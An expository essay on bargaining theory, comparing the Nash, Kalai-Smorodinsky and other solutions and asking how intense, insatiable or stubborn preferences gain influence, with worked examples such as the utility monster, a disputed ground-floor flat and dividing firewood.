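# Influence in bargaining over a shared objective: how intense, insatiable and stubborn preferences gain weight

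## Combining preferences by bargaining, and how influence is measured

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that covers situations where two or more parties could all gain from an agreement but want different terms, and any of them can refuse. It is used to predict which agreement they would reach, or to work out which one an impartial arbitrator ought to propose. *The Bargaining Problem*, by the mathematician John Nash (1950), gave the theory its modern form, with negotiations between employers and unions and trade between two states as examples. Economists now also apply it to tariffs, cartels and married couples.

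The same tools can turn the preferences of many people into one objective. When the members of a family, a committee or a whole population want different things but must act on a single set of goals, one can take as the common goal whatever they would all agree to if they negotiated. Any rule for settling the negotiation gives each party some influence over the result, though not necessarily an equal amount. A party may care more intensely than the others, never have enough, lose little if the talks fail, or refuse to give way. Whether such a party ends up with more than its due depends on the rule and on how influence is defined.

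### Why negotiate instead of voting or adding

A ballot records which option a voter prefers but not how strongly. If three out of five people slightly prefer a plan that would ruin the other two, the plan wins.

Adding up everyone's utility takes the strength of preferences into account again, but it requires a common scale. A utility function represents one party's preferences with numbers, and those preferences don't determine how large the unit should be. If all of A's numbers are doubled, they still represent the same preferences, but A counts twice as much in the sum. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from a few axioms, but *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out that it leaves open how to choose the weights.

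Negotiation can work without a common scale for comparing the parties' preferences. Each party uses only its own preferences to compare a proposal with the other proposals and with no deal, then accepts or refuses. Because each party can veto a proposal, none ends up worse off than it would be with no deal, whereas maximizing the sum of their preferences can sacrifice one party for the benefit of the others.

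A drawback of bargaining is that the result depends on things that a vote or a sum leaves out, above all on what each party would have if the talks collapsed. Utilities also may not contain everything relevant to a fair settlement. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, notes that the theory treats two negotiations as the same problem whenever their utility numbers match, however different they are physically, and that critics have objected to this. A dispute over medicine would have the same solution as one over concert tickets if their utilities matched.

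Kıbrıs also notes that a bargaining rule can describe what negotiators will do, which was Nash's interest, or prescribe what they should accept. Setting a shared objective by bargaining requires the prescriptive use, and an assumption that is plausible for hard-headed negotiators may be much less attractive as advice to an arbitrator.

### Utilities, options and the outcome of failure

Utility numbers come from choices between lotteries. Nash illustrates this with a Mr Smith who may receive a Buick or a Cadillac. Suppose Smith prefers the Cadillac and is indifferent between getting the Buick for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of the Cadillac and a 30% chance of no car. If no car counts as 0 and the Cadillac as 1, the Buick is worth 0.7 to him. The choice of zero and unit is arbitrary, so if u represents Smith's preferences, au + b also represents them for any positive a and any b.

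The feasible set contains all combinations of utilities that the parties could reach by agreement, including agreements to randomise. In Kıbrıs's example, a couple who cannot choose between the park and the cinema toss a coin, so each gets the average of their own utilities from the two outings. Because such lotteries are always available, the feasible set is convex, meaning it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points.

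One point in it, the disagreement point, consists of the utilities the parties get if they reach no agreement. Any party can bring about this point alone by refusing to agree, while every other point needs everyone's consent.

The Pareto frontier is the set of feasible outcomes at which no party can gain unless another loses. Settling anywhere else would be wasteful, but this rules out fewer outcomes than one might hope. Moulin observes in *Cardinal Welfarism* that giving every available resource to one person is typically on the frontier.

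Suppose A and B divide 100 units of a resource and get nothing if they fail to agree. Both have linear utility, so each unit is worth as much to its owner as the one before. If A receives x units and B the rest, A's utility is x and B's is 100 − x. The disagreement point is 0 for both. On a graph of their utilities, the feasible set is a triangle. Its frontier contains all divisions that use up the 100 units and is a straight line from "everything to A" to "everything to B".

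### The Nash solution and its axioms

The Nash solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point:

(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

Here u is a party's utility from the agreement and d is its utility if they fail to agree. In the example the product is x(100 − x). A 90–10 split gives 900, a 60–40 split gives 2,400, and a 50–50 split gives the maximum, 2,500.

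Multiplying gains may look arbitrary, but Nash did not start from the product. He wrote down conditions that a solution should meet and proved that only this rule meets all of them. With the names that Kıbrıs uses, they are:

- Pareto optimality: the agreement lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same after the parties trade places, they get equal utilities.
- Scale invariance: a different zero or unit for someone's utility makes no difference to the actual agreement.
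- Contraction independence: if some options disappear but the agreed one remains, the parties stay with it.

The proof starts from the agreement with the largest product of gains. Scale invariance lets us choose units so that each party gains exactly 1 there. No feasible agreement can then have gains that sum to more than 2, because a small step towards it would raise the product above its maximum of 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetric region whose edge is the line on which gains sum to 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality leave only one possible solution in that larger region, a gain of 1 for each party. That agreement is also in the original set, so by contraction independence it is the solution there too.

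Nash presented symmetry as meaning that the two negotiators are equally skilled. An arbitrator would more naturally read it as impartiality. Most of the controversy concerns contraction independence. If a regulation forbids A to hold more than 50 of the 100 units, the 50–50 split is still possible, so the Nash solution does not move, even though A has lost every option that gave A more than 50 and B has lost none that gave B more than 50. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, quote the economist William Thomson's complaint about such cases: if the losses all hurt one side, "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?"

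### Three alternatives

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, addressed the difficulty with a different set of axioms for two parties. Their solution is the efficient agreement that gives both parties the same fraction of the most each could gain without leaving the other worse off than under disagreement. In the plain example, each could gain at most 100, so each gets 50. Under the regulation, A could gain at most 50 and B still 100. If A gains x, equal fractions require x/50 = (100 − x)/100, so A gets about 33 units and B about 67.

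Kalai and Smorodinsky replace contraction independence with a kind of monotonicity, which requires that a party not end up with less when new options appear and the other party's largest possible gain stays the same. The Nash solution violates this. Suppose A and B can reach gains of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.75, 0.75), or any lottery over these and disagreement. The Nash solution gives each party 0.75. If we add an option worth 1 to A and 0.7 to B, neither party's largest possible gain changes, but the Nash solution moves to the new option and B's gain drops from 0.75 to 0.7. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, both gains rise to about 0.77.

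Someone might instead keep Nash's framework and give up symmetry. The weighted Nash solution raises each party's gain to a power before multiplying:

(u_A − d_A)^p × (u_B − d_B)^(1 − p)

The power p, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the rule assigns to A, and Kıbrıs interprets it as A's bargaining power. Anbarci and Sun credit the rule to Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten (1972), with further treatment by Ehud Kalai (1977). In the division of 100 units, the maximum lies at x = 100p, so a weight of 2/3 gives A about 67 units. According to *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009), Kalai showed that a weighted problem can always be replaced by an ordinary Nash problem with more players. Weights of 2/3 and 1/3, for instance, give the same result as ordinary Nash bargaining among two people with A's preferences and one with B's.

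The weighted sum rule, which belongs to a different family, chooses the outcome with the largest weighted sum of utilities. It does not account for the disagreement point, so it can leave somebody worse off than no deal would. It is also nearly useless in the example. With equal weights, every division of the 100 units has the same total, so the rule cannot choose among them. With slightly unequal weights, the party with the larger weight gets everything. Writing A's utility as 2x instead of x also gives A everything under equal weights, because the plain sum is not scale invariant.

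With linear utilities, the Nash solution, its weighted version with equal weights and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution all give 50 each. If one party's utility flattens out as its share grows, the division moves away from 50–50 and the rules no longer all agree.

### Share, fraction and implied weight

When there is one resource to divide, the natural measure of A's influence on the outcome is A's share of it, here one half. Shares are easy to observe, but they leave out what the units are worth to the people who get them. When the parties disagree about a policy or a moral question, there may also be nothing to divide.

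Measuring influence as a party's gain divided by its largest possible gain avoids the second problem. This fraction makes sense for any kind of outcome and does not depend on the unit of utility, because changing the unit scales both gains by the same factor. In the example, the fraction is again one half for each party. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes these fractions equal by definition.

The implied weight, a less direct measure, is the weight a party would need in a weighted sum of utilities for that sum to select the bargained outcome. Such weights always exist if the feasible set is convex, and *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* explains that they correspond to the slope of the Pareto frontier at the chosen point. They matter when an agreement covers many decisions. If utilities add up across those decisions, the parties reach the frontier only when every decision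 maximises the same weighted sum, so the negotiation in effect gives them a set of weights to apply to each decision.

For the Nash solution one can work them out exactly. Maximising a product of positive gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. Let u be the Nash solution and v any other feasible agreement. Since the feasible set is convex, the parties could also move just a small part of the way from u towards v. At the start of such a move, the logarithm of party i's gain changes at the rate (v_i − u_i)/(u_i − d_i), which is the change in its utility relative to the gain it already has. At a maximum no move can raise the sum of the logarithms, and therefore

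(v_A − u_A)/(u_A − d_A) + (v_B − u_B)/(u_B − d_B) ≤ 0.

Separating the terms in v from those in u shows that u has at least as large a weighted sum as v when party i's weight is 1/(u_i − d_i). Because v could be any feasible agreement, the Nash solution maximises this weighted sum. Under the weighted Nash solution, party i's implied weight becomes p_i/(u_i − d_i), where p_i is its assigned weight. The argument holds for any number of parties.

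Less formally, switching away from the Nash solution never raises one party's gain by a larger percentage than it lowers the other's. Each party's gain multiplied by its weight also equals 1, so on the rescaled utilities the gains are equal and have the largest possible sum. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1969 that no other scale-invariant rule combines these two properties, as Rachmilevitch recounts in *The Nash bargaining solution* (2023).

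Nash's numerical example is a good test of the derivation. Bill and Jack barter nine objects without money, and each values a bundle at the sum of the values of its objects. In the Nash solution, Bill gives Jack the book, whip, ball and bat for the pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the implied weights are 1/12 and 1/5. If the derivation is right, giving each object to whoever has the higher weighted utility for it should produce the same deal.

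| Object | First owner | Utility to Bill | times 1/12 | Utility to Jack | times 1/5 | Final owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book | Bill | 2 | 0.17 | 4 | 0.80 | Jack |
| Whip | Bill | 2 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.40 | Jack |
| Ball | Bill | 2 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.20 | Jack |
| Bat | Bill | 2 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.40 | Jack |
| Box | Bill | 4 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.20 | Bill |
| Pen | Jack | 10 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.20 | Bill |
| Toy | Jack | 4 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.20 | Bill |
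| Knife | Jack | 6 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.40 | Bill |
| Hat | Jack | 2 | 0.17 | 2 | 0.40 | Jack |

It does. With equal weights Bill would have kept the ball, which is worth 2 to him and 1 to Jack.

Jack's utility counts 2.4 times as much per unit as Bill's, but this ratio does not show that Jack is the stronger bargainer. Nash calls the utility functions in this example arbitrary, and changing Jack's unit would change the ratio. Implied weights are meaningful only after normalisation, a convention that puts both utilities on one scale. One option is to set disagreement to 0 and each party's largest possible gain to 1. Bill could have gained at most 18 and Jack, with the help of a lottery, 8.5. Bill therefore gets 67% of his largest gain and Jack 59%, and their implied weights on the normalised scale are 1.5 and 1.7. Jack has the higher weight because he got a smaller fraction of his largest gain,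 and at any Nash solution the weight on this scale is 1 divided by that fraction. A party with a high implied weight on this scale may therefore have gained little.

Straight frontiers cause a different problem. If A and B divide 100 units and A's assigned weight is 2/3, A gets about 66.7 units and B gets about 33.3. Their implied weights, (2/3)/66.7 and (1/3)/33.3, both equal 0.01, even though A has twice as much as B by share and by fraction.

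### Measuring power by changing preferences

All these measures use only the outcome, and the economists Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the outcome may not be enough. For example, three allied countries might have to decide how to respond to an aggressor. One is hawkish, one is dovish, and the third wants a measured response, which is what they agree on. The moderate country may dominate the alliance, or the hawk and the dove may have compromised while the moderate country had no say. To find out, one would need to know what the alliance would have done if the moderate country had wanted something else.

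Their measure turns this question into a calculation. Take a party n and replace its preferences with those of another party m, with everything else as before. Work out the new outcome, and record how much n loses, judged by the preferences n really has. Then divide by the loss that the same replacement would cause if n were a "local dictator", a party whose preferences settle the outcome as fully as if everybody shared them. Do this for each other party with different preferences and take the average:

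power of n = average over m of [V(actual) − V(n has m's preferences)] / [V(all have n's preferences) − V(all have m's preferences)]

V is always n's utility according to its real preferences. Görlach and Motz show that this is the only formula that satisfies five axioms. Two axioms fix the ends of the scale, at 0 for a party whose preferences never make a difference and 1 for a local dictator. Another makes power proportional to the effect of a change in preferences relative to the size of that change. The remaining two cover lotteries over games and adding hypothetical preferences that no party holds.

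When A and B divide 100 units, A gets 50. If A had B's preferences, both would want B to have everything, and A would get 0, a difference of 50. If A were a dictator, the difference would be 100. A's power is the ratio of these differences, 50/100, which equals its share. Görlach and Motz prove that power equals the expected share whenever the parties divide a single surplus, each party's utility is its share, and the outcomes in the calculation are efficient.

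Without efficiency, a player's expected share and power can differ greatly. In one example, player 1 receives a whole cake with probability 0.9. Otherwise, player 2 proposes a division that player 1 can only accept or reject, and player 2 keeps everything. Player 1 expects 0.9 of the cake but has a power of 0, because the outcome would be the same even if player 1 wanted to give the cake away. The paper acknowledges that there are arguments for either measure. But varying the preferences while holding the rules constant is a more direct way to test whether a type of preference gets its holder more than looking at a share that may be due to luck.

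Power in this sense can be negative. Suppose three players with ideal points 0, 0.5 and 1 choose a number between 0 and 1. Player 1 makes player 2 an offer, and if player 2 declines, players 2 and 3 bargain and settle at 0.75. Player 2 likes 0.25 and 0.75 equally, so player 1 offers 0.25 and player 2 accepts. If player 3's ideal point had also been 0.5, the result would have been 0.5, which is closer to player 3's actual ideal point of 1. Player 3's power is therefore −0.25, while each of the others has a power of 0.5.

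In a cartel whose members cannot pay one another, the formula reduces, under mild assumptions, to a firm's profit divided by the profit it would earn as a monopolist. This ratio closely resembles the fraction of the largest possible gain. Görlach and Motz give the example of three firms with unit costs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, whose monopoly profits would be 0.20, 0.16 and 0.12. A profit of 0.06 would mean a power of 0.5 for the high-cost firm and 0.3 for the low-cost one.

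### What counts as disproportionate

The regulation that limits A to 50 units shows how far the verdicts can differ within a single negotiation.

| Rule | Units to A and B | Fraction of largest possible gain, A and B | Implied weights per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 50 and 50 | 100% and 50% | A's equal to B's, or higher by any amount |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 33 and 67 | 67% and 67% | Equal |

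The Nash solution gives A and B equal shares, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives B twice A's share. Measured by fraction instead, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution treats them equally and the Nash solution favours A. Implied weights don't resolve the disagreement, because the Nash solution is at a corner of the feasible set, where a whole range of weights selects the same point. The Görlach-Motz measure agrees with the fraction for A, whose power is 1 under the Nash solution and 2/3 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. A and B could therefore each complain, about the same two divisions, that the other has disproportionate influence, and neither would be mistaken. Such a complaint is definite only if it specifies a measure and the proportion that the complainant would have accepted as right.

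## Intensity: when caring more counts and when it does not

A party that claims extra influence because it "cares more" could mean either of two things. It could care more than the other parties do, or it could care more about this issue than about its own other issues. Gerasimou (2026), in *Efficient Allocation with Ordinal Preference Intensities*, gives an example in which the two come apart. Three football fans will each get a ticket to one of three World Cup matches, which they value as follows:

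| | Fan 1 | Fan 2 | Fan 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match | $2,000 | $100 | $20 |
| Second match | $1,500 | $40 | $30 |
| Third match | $800 | $20 | $50 |

Fan 3 prefers the third match, but fans 1 and 2 both want the first. Seeing it instead of the second match is worth $500 to fan 1 and $60 to fan 2. If a dollar means the same to everyone, fan 1 cares more, and the allocation with the largest total value gives fan 1 the first match. But moving from the third match to the second is worth more to fan 1, $700, and only $20 to fan 2. Gerasimou proposes ranking each improvement against the same person's other possible improvements, and by that test fan 2 should get the first match. The paper doesn't say which allocation is better, though it notes that fan 1 may simply be richer.

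The Nash solution also gives fan 2 the first match, if we read the dollar values as utilities and assume that nobody gets a ticket without an agreement. The product of the three gains is 1,500 × 100 × 50, or 7.5 million, compared with 4 million if fans 1 and 2 swap tickets, and no lottery over the possible allocations gives a higher product.

### Caring more than other people

If we add up utilities on a common scale, the stronger preference wins. People often want this. Gerasimou quotes Harsanyi as saying that, in choosing which friend to give a spare Mozart concert ticket, he would certainly consider who would enjoy it most.

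Maximizing the sum of utilities looks less attractive when the same person wins every time. Suppose A and B divide 100 units of income. A's utility from x units is √x and B's is 2√x, so B gets twice as much utility as A from the same income. The sum is largest when one more unit would add equally to either person's utility, which happens when A has 20 units and B has 80. *Equality of What?* (Sen 1979) describes a case like this in which A has a disability and B is a "pleasure-wizard". A is worse off both because A gets less utility from the same income and because A receives less income.

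Sen notes that disability need not have this effect. If an extra unit of income helped A more than B when their incomes were equal, the sum would favour A. The problem arises only when someone is worse off and also gains less from extra income. To object to the plain sum, one need only give disadvantage some weight of its own, even if efficiency sometimes outweighs it.

### The utility monster

The philosopher Robert Nozick took this to its limit in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His argument against utilitarianism has roughly these steps:

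- The best distribution is the one with the largest total utility.
- Different people's gains and losses have a common scale, so we can add them.
- There could be a "utility monster", which always gains more from a resource than anyone else loses by giving it up.
- Every transfer to the monster would then increase the total, so everyone else would have to be "sacrificed in the monster's maw".
- That is unacceptable, so the best distribution is not always the one with the largest total.

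Switching from total to average utility doesn't help. In another passage, which the blog Conversable Economist (2019) reprints, Nozick points out that maximising the average would let a person kill everybody else if doing so made him ecstatic.

Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the monster is a "deep impossibility". Billions of people would be living in misery that a small fraction of the monster's resources could relieve. For total well-being to be higher despite this misery, the monster's life would have to be millions of times better than any life we know, and Parfit doubted that we can imagine such a life even dimly.

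Ponthiere (2024), in *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?*, answers that the monster does not need a good life. Resources go to whoever gains most from each further unit, however well or badly off that person is. In the example of A and B, suppose that B's utility is 2√x − 20 because B is in constant pain. B is now worse off than A even with 80 units, but maximizing the sum still gives B 80, because subtracting 20 does not change how much another unit adds. Ponthiere also points out that the monster's gain from a unit has to exceed only the loss of the person who gives it up, not everyone's combined losses.

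I think this meets Parfit's objection only in part.

If utility is a multiple of √x and the monster shares 100 units with nine ordinary people, it only has to be about 9.5 times as responsive as they are to leave each of them a single unit. With eight billion ordinary people, it has to be about 270,000 times as responsive to leave each of them a tenth of an equal share. The monster would also have to gain more from a loaf of bread than a starving person would, even when it already owned nearly everything, which is also hard to imagine.

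Ponthiere considers a milder case, in which people are alike except that some live longer. Long-lived people spread their resources over more years, so an extra unit adds more to their lifetime utility. Ponthiere estimates that the longer-lived half of Australians live about 40% longer than the other half. Maximising total utility would then leave each short-lived person about 83% of an equal share, which Ponthiere accepts need not count as predation. Nozick, however, held that people are separate and that nobody should be sacrificed for the benefit of others, and even a small transfer can violate that principle.

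Another way to avoid this problem is to choose the scale so that equal marginal utility means equal moral importance. A utility monster could then claim everything only if we had already decided that its gains matter that much. Sen thinks this version of utilitarianism meets little resistance mainly because it has so little content.

Another option is to keep the common scale but give up the plain sum. Prioritarians apply a function to each person's well-being that rises ever more slowly, then add up the results, so a given benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, discusses one family of such functions, the Atkinson family, in which a single parameter sets the degree of priority. A parameter of 1/2 makes the split between A and B more equal, at 39 and 61 units. But a monster would still take almost everything. If B gets 1,000 times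 as much utility as A from the same income, A is left with about 1 unit. With a parameter of 2, the priority is strong enough to give A the larger share, 61 units in the original case and 99 in the extreme one.

### Why the Nash solution ignores the scale

Under the Nash solution, the monster gets no more than anyone else. Multiplying all of B's utilities by 1,000 makes the product of gains 1,000 times as large for every possible agreement, so the same agreement still has the largest product. If A's utility is √x, each gets 50 units whether B's utility is 2√x or 1,000√x. The multiplication makes B's gain 1,000 times as large and its implied weight one-thousandth as large, so the two changes cancel. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is also unaffected by the scale of B's utilities.

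Nebel points out that "multiplying well-being by 1,000" is ambiguous. It may be a change of unit, like giving a distance in metres instead of kilometres, or a real change, like moving 1,000 times as far away. A change of unit should obviously make no difference to who gets what. Whether a real change should make a difference is a moral question, and Nebel argues that we can keep the two apart by treating well-being as a quantity with a dimension, such as 2 utils, instead of a bare number. The Nash solution gives the same answer in both cases. It could hardly do otherwise with the information it uses, since a person who came to care 1,000 times as much about everything would still make the same choices between lotteries. (Whether there are facts about how one person's utility compares with another's is a separate dispute.)

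A rule that does respond to the scale need not favour the party that cares more. Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, starts from different axioms and proves that parties who satisfy them must be comparing their utilities with one another. The resulting solutions keep the parties' gains in a fixed proportion. If the proportion is one to one, a party that gets more utility from each unit needs fewer units to match the other's gain, so it receives fewer. The table shows how each approach would divide the 100 units.

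| Rule | Units to A and B if B gets twice A's utility from the same income | Units to A and B if B gets 1,000 times A's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 20 and 80 | 0.0001 and 99.9999 |
| Prioritarian sum, parameter 1/2 | 39 and 61 | 1 and 99 |
| Nash solution | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| Prioritarian sum, parameter 2 | 61 and 39 | 99 and 1 |
| Equal gains | 80 and 20 | 99.9999 and 0.0001 |

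The Nash solution is in the middle because the Atkinson function with a parameter of 1 is the logarithm, so the prioritarian sum selects the same division as the Nash solution. At that value, the extra priority for the person with less well-being exactly offsets the other person's greater efficiency.

The Nash solution ignores the scale of each person's utility but still takes into account how strongly people want things. INET's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* objects to the usual claim that the solution involves no comparison between people. At the solution, the utility each party would get from a little more cake, divided by that party's total gain so far, is the same for both. The rule therefore compares how much Jack values a second slice relative to his first with how much Jill values a second slice relative to hers. Shapley (1967) remarks in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*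 that negotiators have to decide how badly they want something as well as what they want. Under the Nash solution, "how badly" means compared with the other things the same person could have.

### Trading one issue for another

Suppose A and B disagree about two yes/no issues. A wants yes on both and B wants no on both. Winning the first issue is worth 0.9 to A and winning the second is worth 0.1, while B values each at 0.5. If they fail to agree, both get zero. There are four possible outcomes without lotteries:

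| First issue | Second issue | A's utility | B's utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | A wins | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A wins | B wins | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| B wins | A wins | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| B wins | B wins | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The best of these gives the first issue to A and the second to B. No lottery improves on it. If B always wins the second issue and A wins the first with probability p, the product is 0.9p × (1 − 0.5p), which rises until p reaches 1. Giving A some chance of winning the second issue as well would add little to A's utility and take a lot from B's, so the product would fall. The Nash solution is therefore for each party to win one issue, which gives A 0.9 of its maximum utility and B 0.5.

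If they had negotiated each issue separately, they would have tossed a coin each time, and both would have expected 0.5. When they negotiate both together, A gives up a 50% chance of winning the second issue, worth 0.05 to A, for another 50% chance of winning the first, worth 0.45. B makes the opposite exchange and still expects 0.5, because B values the two issues equally. So A gains 0.4 from the trade at no loss to B. Bill and Jack gained in the same way when they bartered their nine objects.

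A wins only the first issue, however strongly it feels about that issue. If A valued the issues at 0.51 and 0.49, the agreement would be the same, but A would get only 0.51 from it. The stronger A's preference between the two issues, the more A gains from the exchange.

B might still object that A keeps the whole benefit of the trade. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, they would share it. B would win the second issue and have a 29% chance of winning the first, and each party would get about 0.64 of its maximum.

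How much there is to share also depends on B's preferences. If B valued the issues at 0.1 and 0.9, the same exchange would give both parties 0.9. If B valued them at 0.8 and 0.2, both would mainly want the first issue, so they would have much less to trade. Under the Nash solution, B would win the second issue and A would win the first with a probability of 62.5%. A would get about 0.56 and B would get 0.5.

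These weights also reflect more than how much a person cares. A's 0.9 means that A is indifferent between winning only the first issue for certain and a lottery with a 90% chance of winning both and a 10% chance of losing both. A cautious person might give that answer because they dislike the gamble. Gerasimou notes that utilities derived from lotteries mix the strength of a preference with the person's attitude to risk, so some apparent intensity in a bargain may be caution.

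### A mild wish against a desperate need

Suppose A uses a wheelchair and needs the only ground-floor flat in a building, while B would quite like it for the garden. If they can't agree, the landlord will let it to someone else. On each person's own scale, getting the flat has a utility of 1 and not getting it has a utility of 0, so the Nash solution is a coin toss. Many people would find this outrageous, and it follows directly from ignoring how the two scales compare.

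A defender of the Nash solution can reply that the example is too narrow. In real life, A and B have other things to settle, such as parking or rent. If B only mildly wants the flat, B will gladly trade it for something else that A is willing to concede. The two-issue example supports this reply, because A wins the issue that matters most to A without anyone comparing A's feelings with B's.

But the reply works only when there are other issues. If we remove the second issue from that example, A's chance of winning the first drops from 100% to 50%, even though A cares about it just as much as before. If there is only one yes/no decision, every pair of opposed preferences looks the same once we set each side's utility to 0 for losing and 1 for winning.

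Several grades of the same good can partly substitute for other issues. *Who Cares More?* (Ortoleva, Safonov and Yariv, 2021) studies how to allocate goods such as public housing, medical appointments and school places without prices, when people rank them similarly but value them differently. In some cases, a planner can learn who cares more about the top grade by offering a choice between a middling place and a lottery that gives either one of the best places or a much worse one. People for whom the best places stand out will choose the lottery. But this only reveals how much someone values the best places relative to the others. The groups in the model differ in the curvature of their utility functions, which stays the same if we multiply all of a person's utilities by 1,000. If it were best to give one group all the better places, the method would fail, because everyone would claim to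 belong to that group.

Even a wider negotiation doesn't always protect the desperate party. For example, A might desperately need both the flat and the only accessible parking space, valuing them equally, while B mildly wants the flat and has no use for the parking space. A's weights on the flat and the parking space are then 0.5 and 0.5, and B's are 1 and 0. If A gets the parking space and also gets the flat with probability p, the product of gains is 0.5(1 + p)(1 − p), which is largest when p is zero, so B gets the flat for certain. Because the flat is all B wants, B's mild wish for it carries B's full weight, and A has nothing to offer in exchange.

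When there is nothing to trade, A's need affects the outcome only as far as B sympathises with A. Suppose again that only the flat is at stake, but B gets half as much utility from A having it as from having it. B is now better off if either of them gets the flat than if a stranger does, and the Nash solution gives it to A for certain. With less sympathy, A would get it with a probability between 50% and 100%, and with none, it would be a coin toss again.

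INET similarly criticizes the Nash solution for comparing people without considering their needs. Adding up utilities does not solve the problem, because needing something is different from getting a lot of utility from it. Sen cites the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's *Preference and Urgency* (1975) for arguments against equating the two. If A's disability also meant that A got less enjoyment than B from living in the flat, maximizing the sum of utilities would give it to B, while the Nash solution would still give A an even chance.

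## Insatiability: why the party that never has enough gets most of the resource

Under the Nash solution, a party's share depends on the shape of its utility function, particularly how soon the function levels off as the share grows. Multiplying all of the party's utilities by 1,000 does not change its share.

Suppose again that A and B divide 100 units, this time loads of firewood, and get nothing if they fail to agree. A sells firewood at a fixed price, so the hundredth load is worth as much to A as the first. B heats a cabin with it. The first few loads keep B from freezing, later ones warm the spare room, and eventually another load hardly matters. A's preference is insatiable and B's is satiable. Plotted against the number of loads, A's utility is a straight line and B's is a curve that flattens.

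A convenient family of curves is y^a, where y is the number of units B gets and a is between 0 and 1. The smaller a is, the sooner the curve flattens and the more satiable B is. At a = 0.5, B gets half of its largest possible utility from the first 25 units, and at a = 0.1, from the first tenth of a unit. None of these curves ever becomes completely flat, so B would always take another unit if it were free.

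### How the Nash solution divides the firewood

If A gets x units, the product of the gains is x(100 − x)^a. Its logarithm, log x + a log(100 − x), has its maximum at the same division. Giving A slightly more raises the first term at the rate 1/x and lowers the second at the rate a/(100 − x). At the maximum these rates are equal:

1/x = a/(100 − x), so x = 100/(1 + a).

A's share is therefore 1/(1 + a).

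| a | Units to A | Units to B | A's fraction of its maximum utility | B's fraction of its maximum utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| 0.1 | 90.9 | 9.1 | 0.909 | 0.787 |
| 0.01 | 99.0 | 1.0 | 0.990 | 0.955 |

If a = 0.5 and the parties start with 50 units each, giving A one more unit raises its gain by 2%. B loses 2% of its units but only about 1% of its gain, because its utility is a square root. The product of their gains rises, so the Nash solution gives A more. When A has 66.7 units, another unit raises A's gain by 1.5%. That unit is now 3% of B's holding, and losing it reduces B's gain by 1.5%, so the product stops rising.

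Economists call the percentage change in utility for a 1% change in the share its elasticity. A utility function that is a straight line through zero has elasticity 1, and the function y^a, where y is the share, has elasticity a. At the Nash solution, the parties' shares are in the same ratio as their elasticities. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, prove a general version for smooth utility functions that flatten as the share grows. If we replace one bargainer with another, the newcomer gets more than its predecessor exactly when its elasticity at the old agreement is higher.

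A low exponent thus has the same effect on the division as a low assigned weight. With linear utilities and weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the weighted Nash solution also gives A 66.7 units. An observer who saw only the division could not tell whether A got more because the rule favoured A or because B had less use for firewood. If A had the same square-root curve as B, they would split the firewood equally, so at a = 0.5 A gets 16.7 more units by being insatiable.

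With more than two parties, shares remain proportional to exponents. If A faces nine people whose utilities are all square roots, A gets 18 units, well under half of the total, and each of them gets 9. If the nine instead have exponents of 0.1, A gets 53 units and each of them gets about 5.

The total amount doesn't affect these shares, but this is peculiar to the curves y^a. The total does matter when B's utility approaches a ceiling. Suppose B's utility is 1 − e^(−y/10), so that 10 units bring B 63% of the way to the ceiling and 20 units bring B 86%.

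| Units to divide | Units to B | B's share | B's fraction of its maximum utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4 | 44% | 0.57 |
| 100 | 21.8 | 22% | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 45.7 | 5% | 0.99 |

As the total grows, A's share approaches 100%. B also gets more units, and soon has nearly all the utility it can get from firewood.

### Other rules, and why B has the larger implied weight

At a = 0.5, the other rules also give A more than half. In the table, each party's utility ranges from 0 (no firewood) to 1 (all of it).

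| Rule | Units to A | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 61.8 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Nash solution | 66.7 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| Sum of 0-to-1 utilities | 75 | 0.750 | 0.500 |

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum possible gain. B needs fewer units than A to reach any given fraction, so A gets more units. Maximizing the sum of utilities moves units from B to A as long as A gains more from each unit than B loses, which leaves B with 25.

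Under the Nash solution, A gets more units than B and a larger fraction of its maximum. Yet B, like Jack in the barter example, has the larger implied weight, 1.73 to A's 1.5. At this split, moving one more unit of firewood from B to A would add 0.01 to A's utility and subtract about 0.0087 from B's, so maximizing an equally weighted sum would give A more than the Nash solution does. For a weighted sum to leave A with 66.7 units, B's utility has to count about 15% more than A's. B's larger weight therefore shows how much better B does under the Nash solution than under an equally weighted sum.

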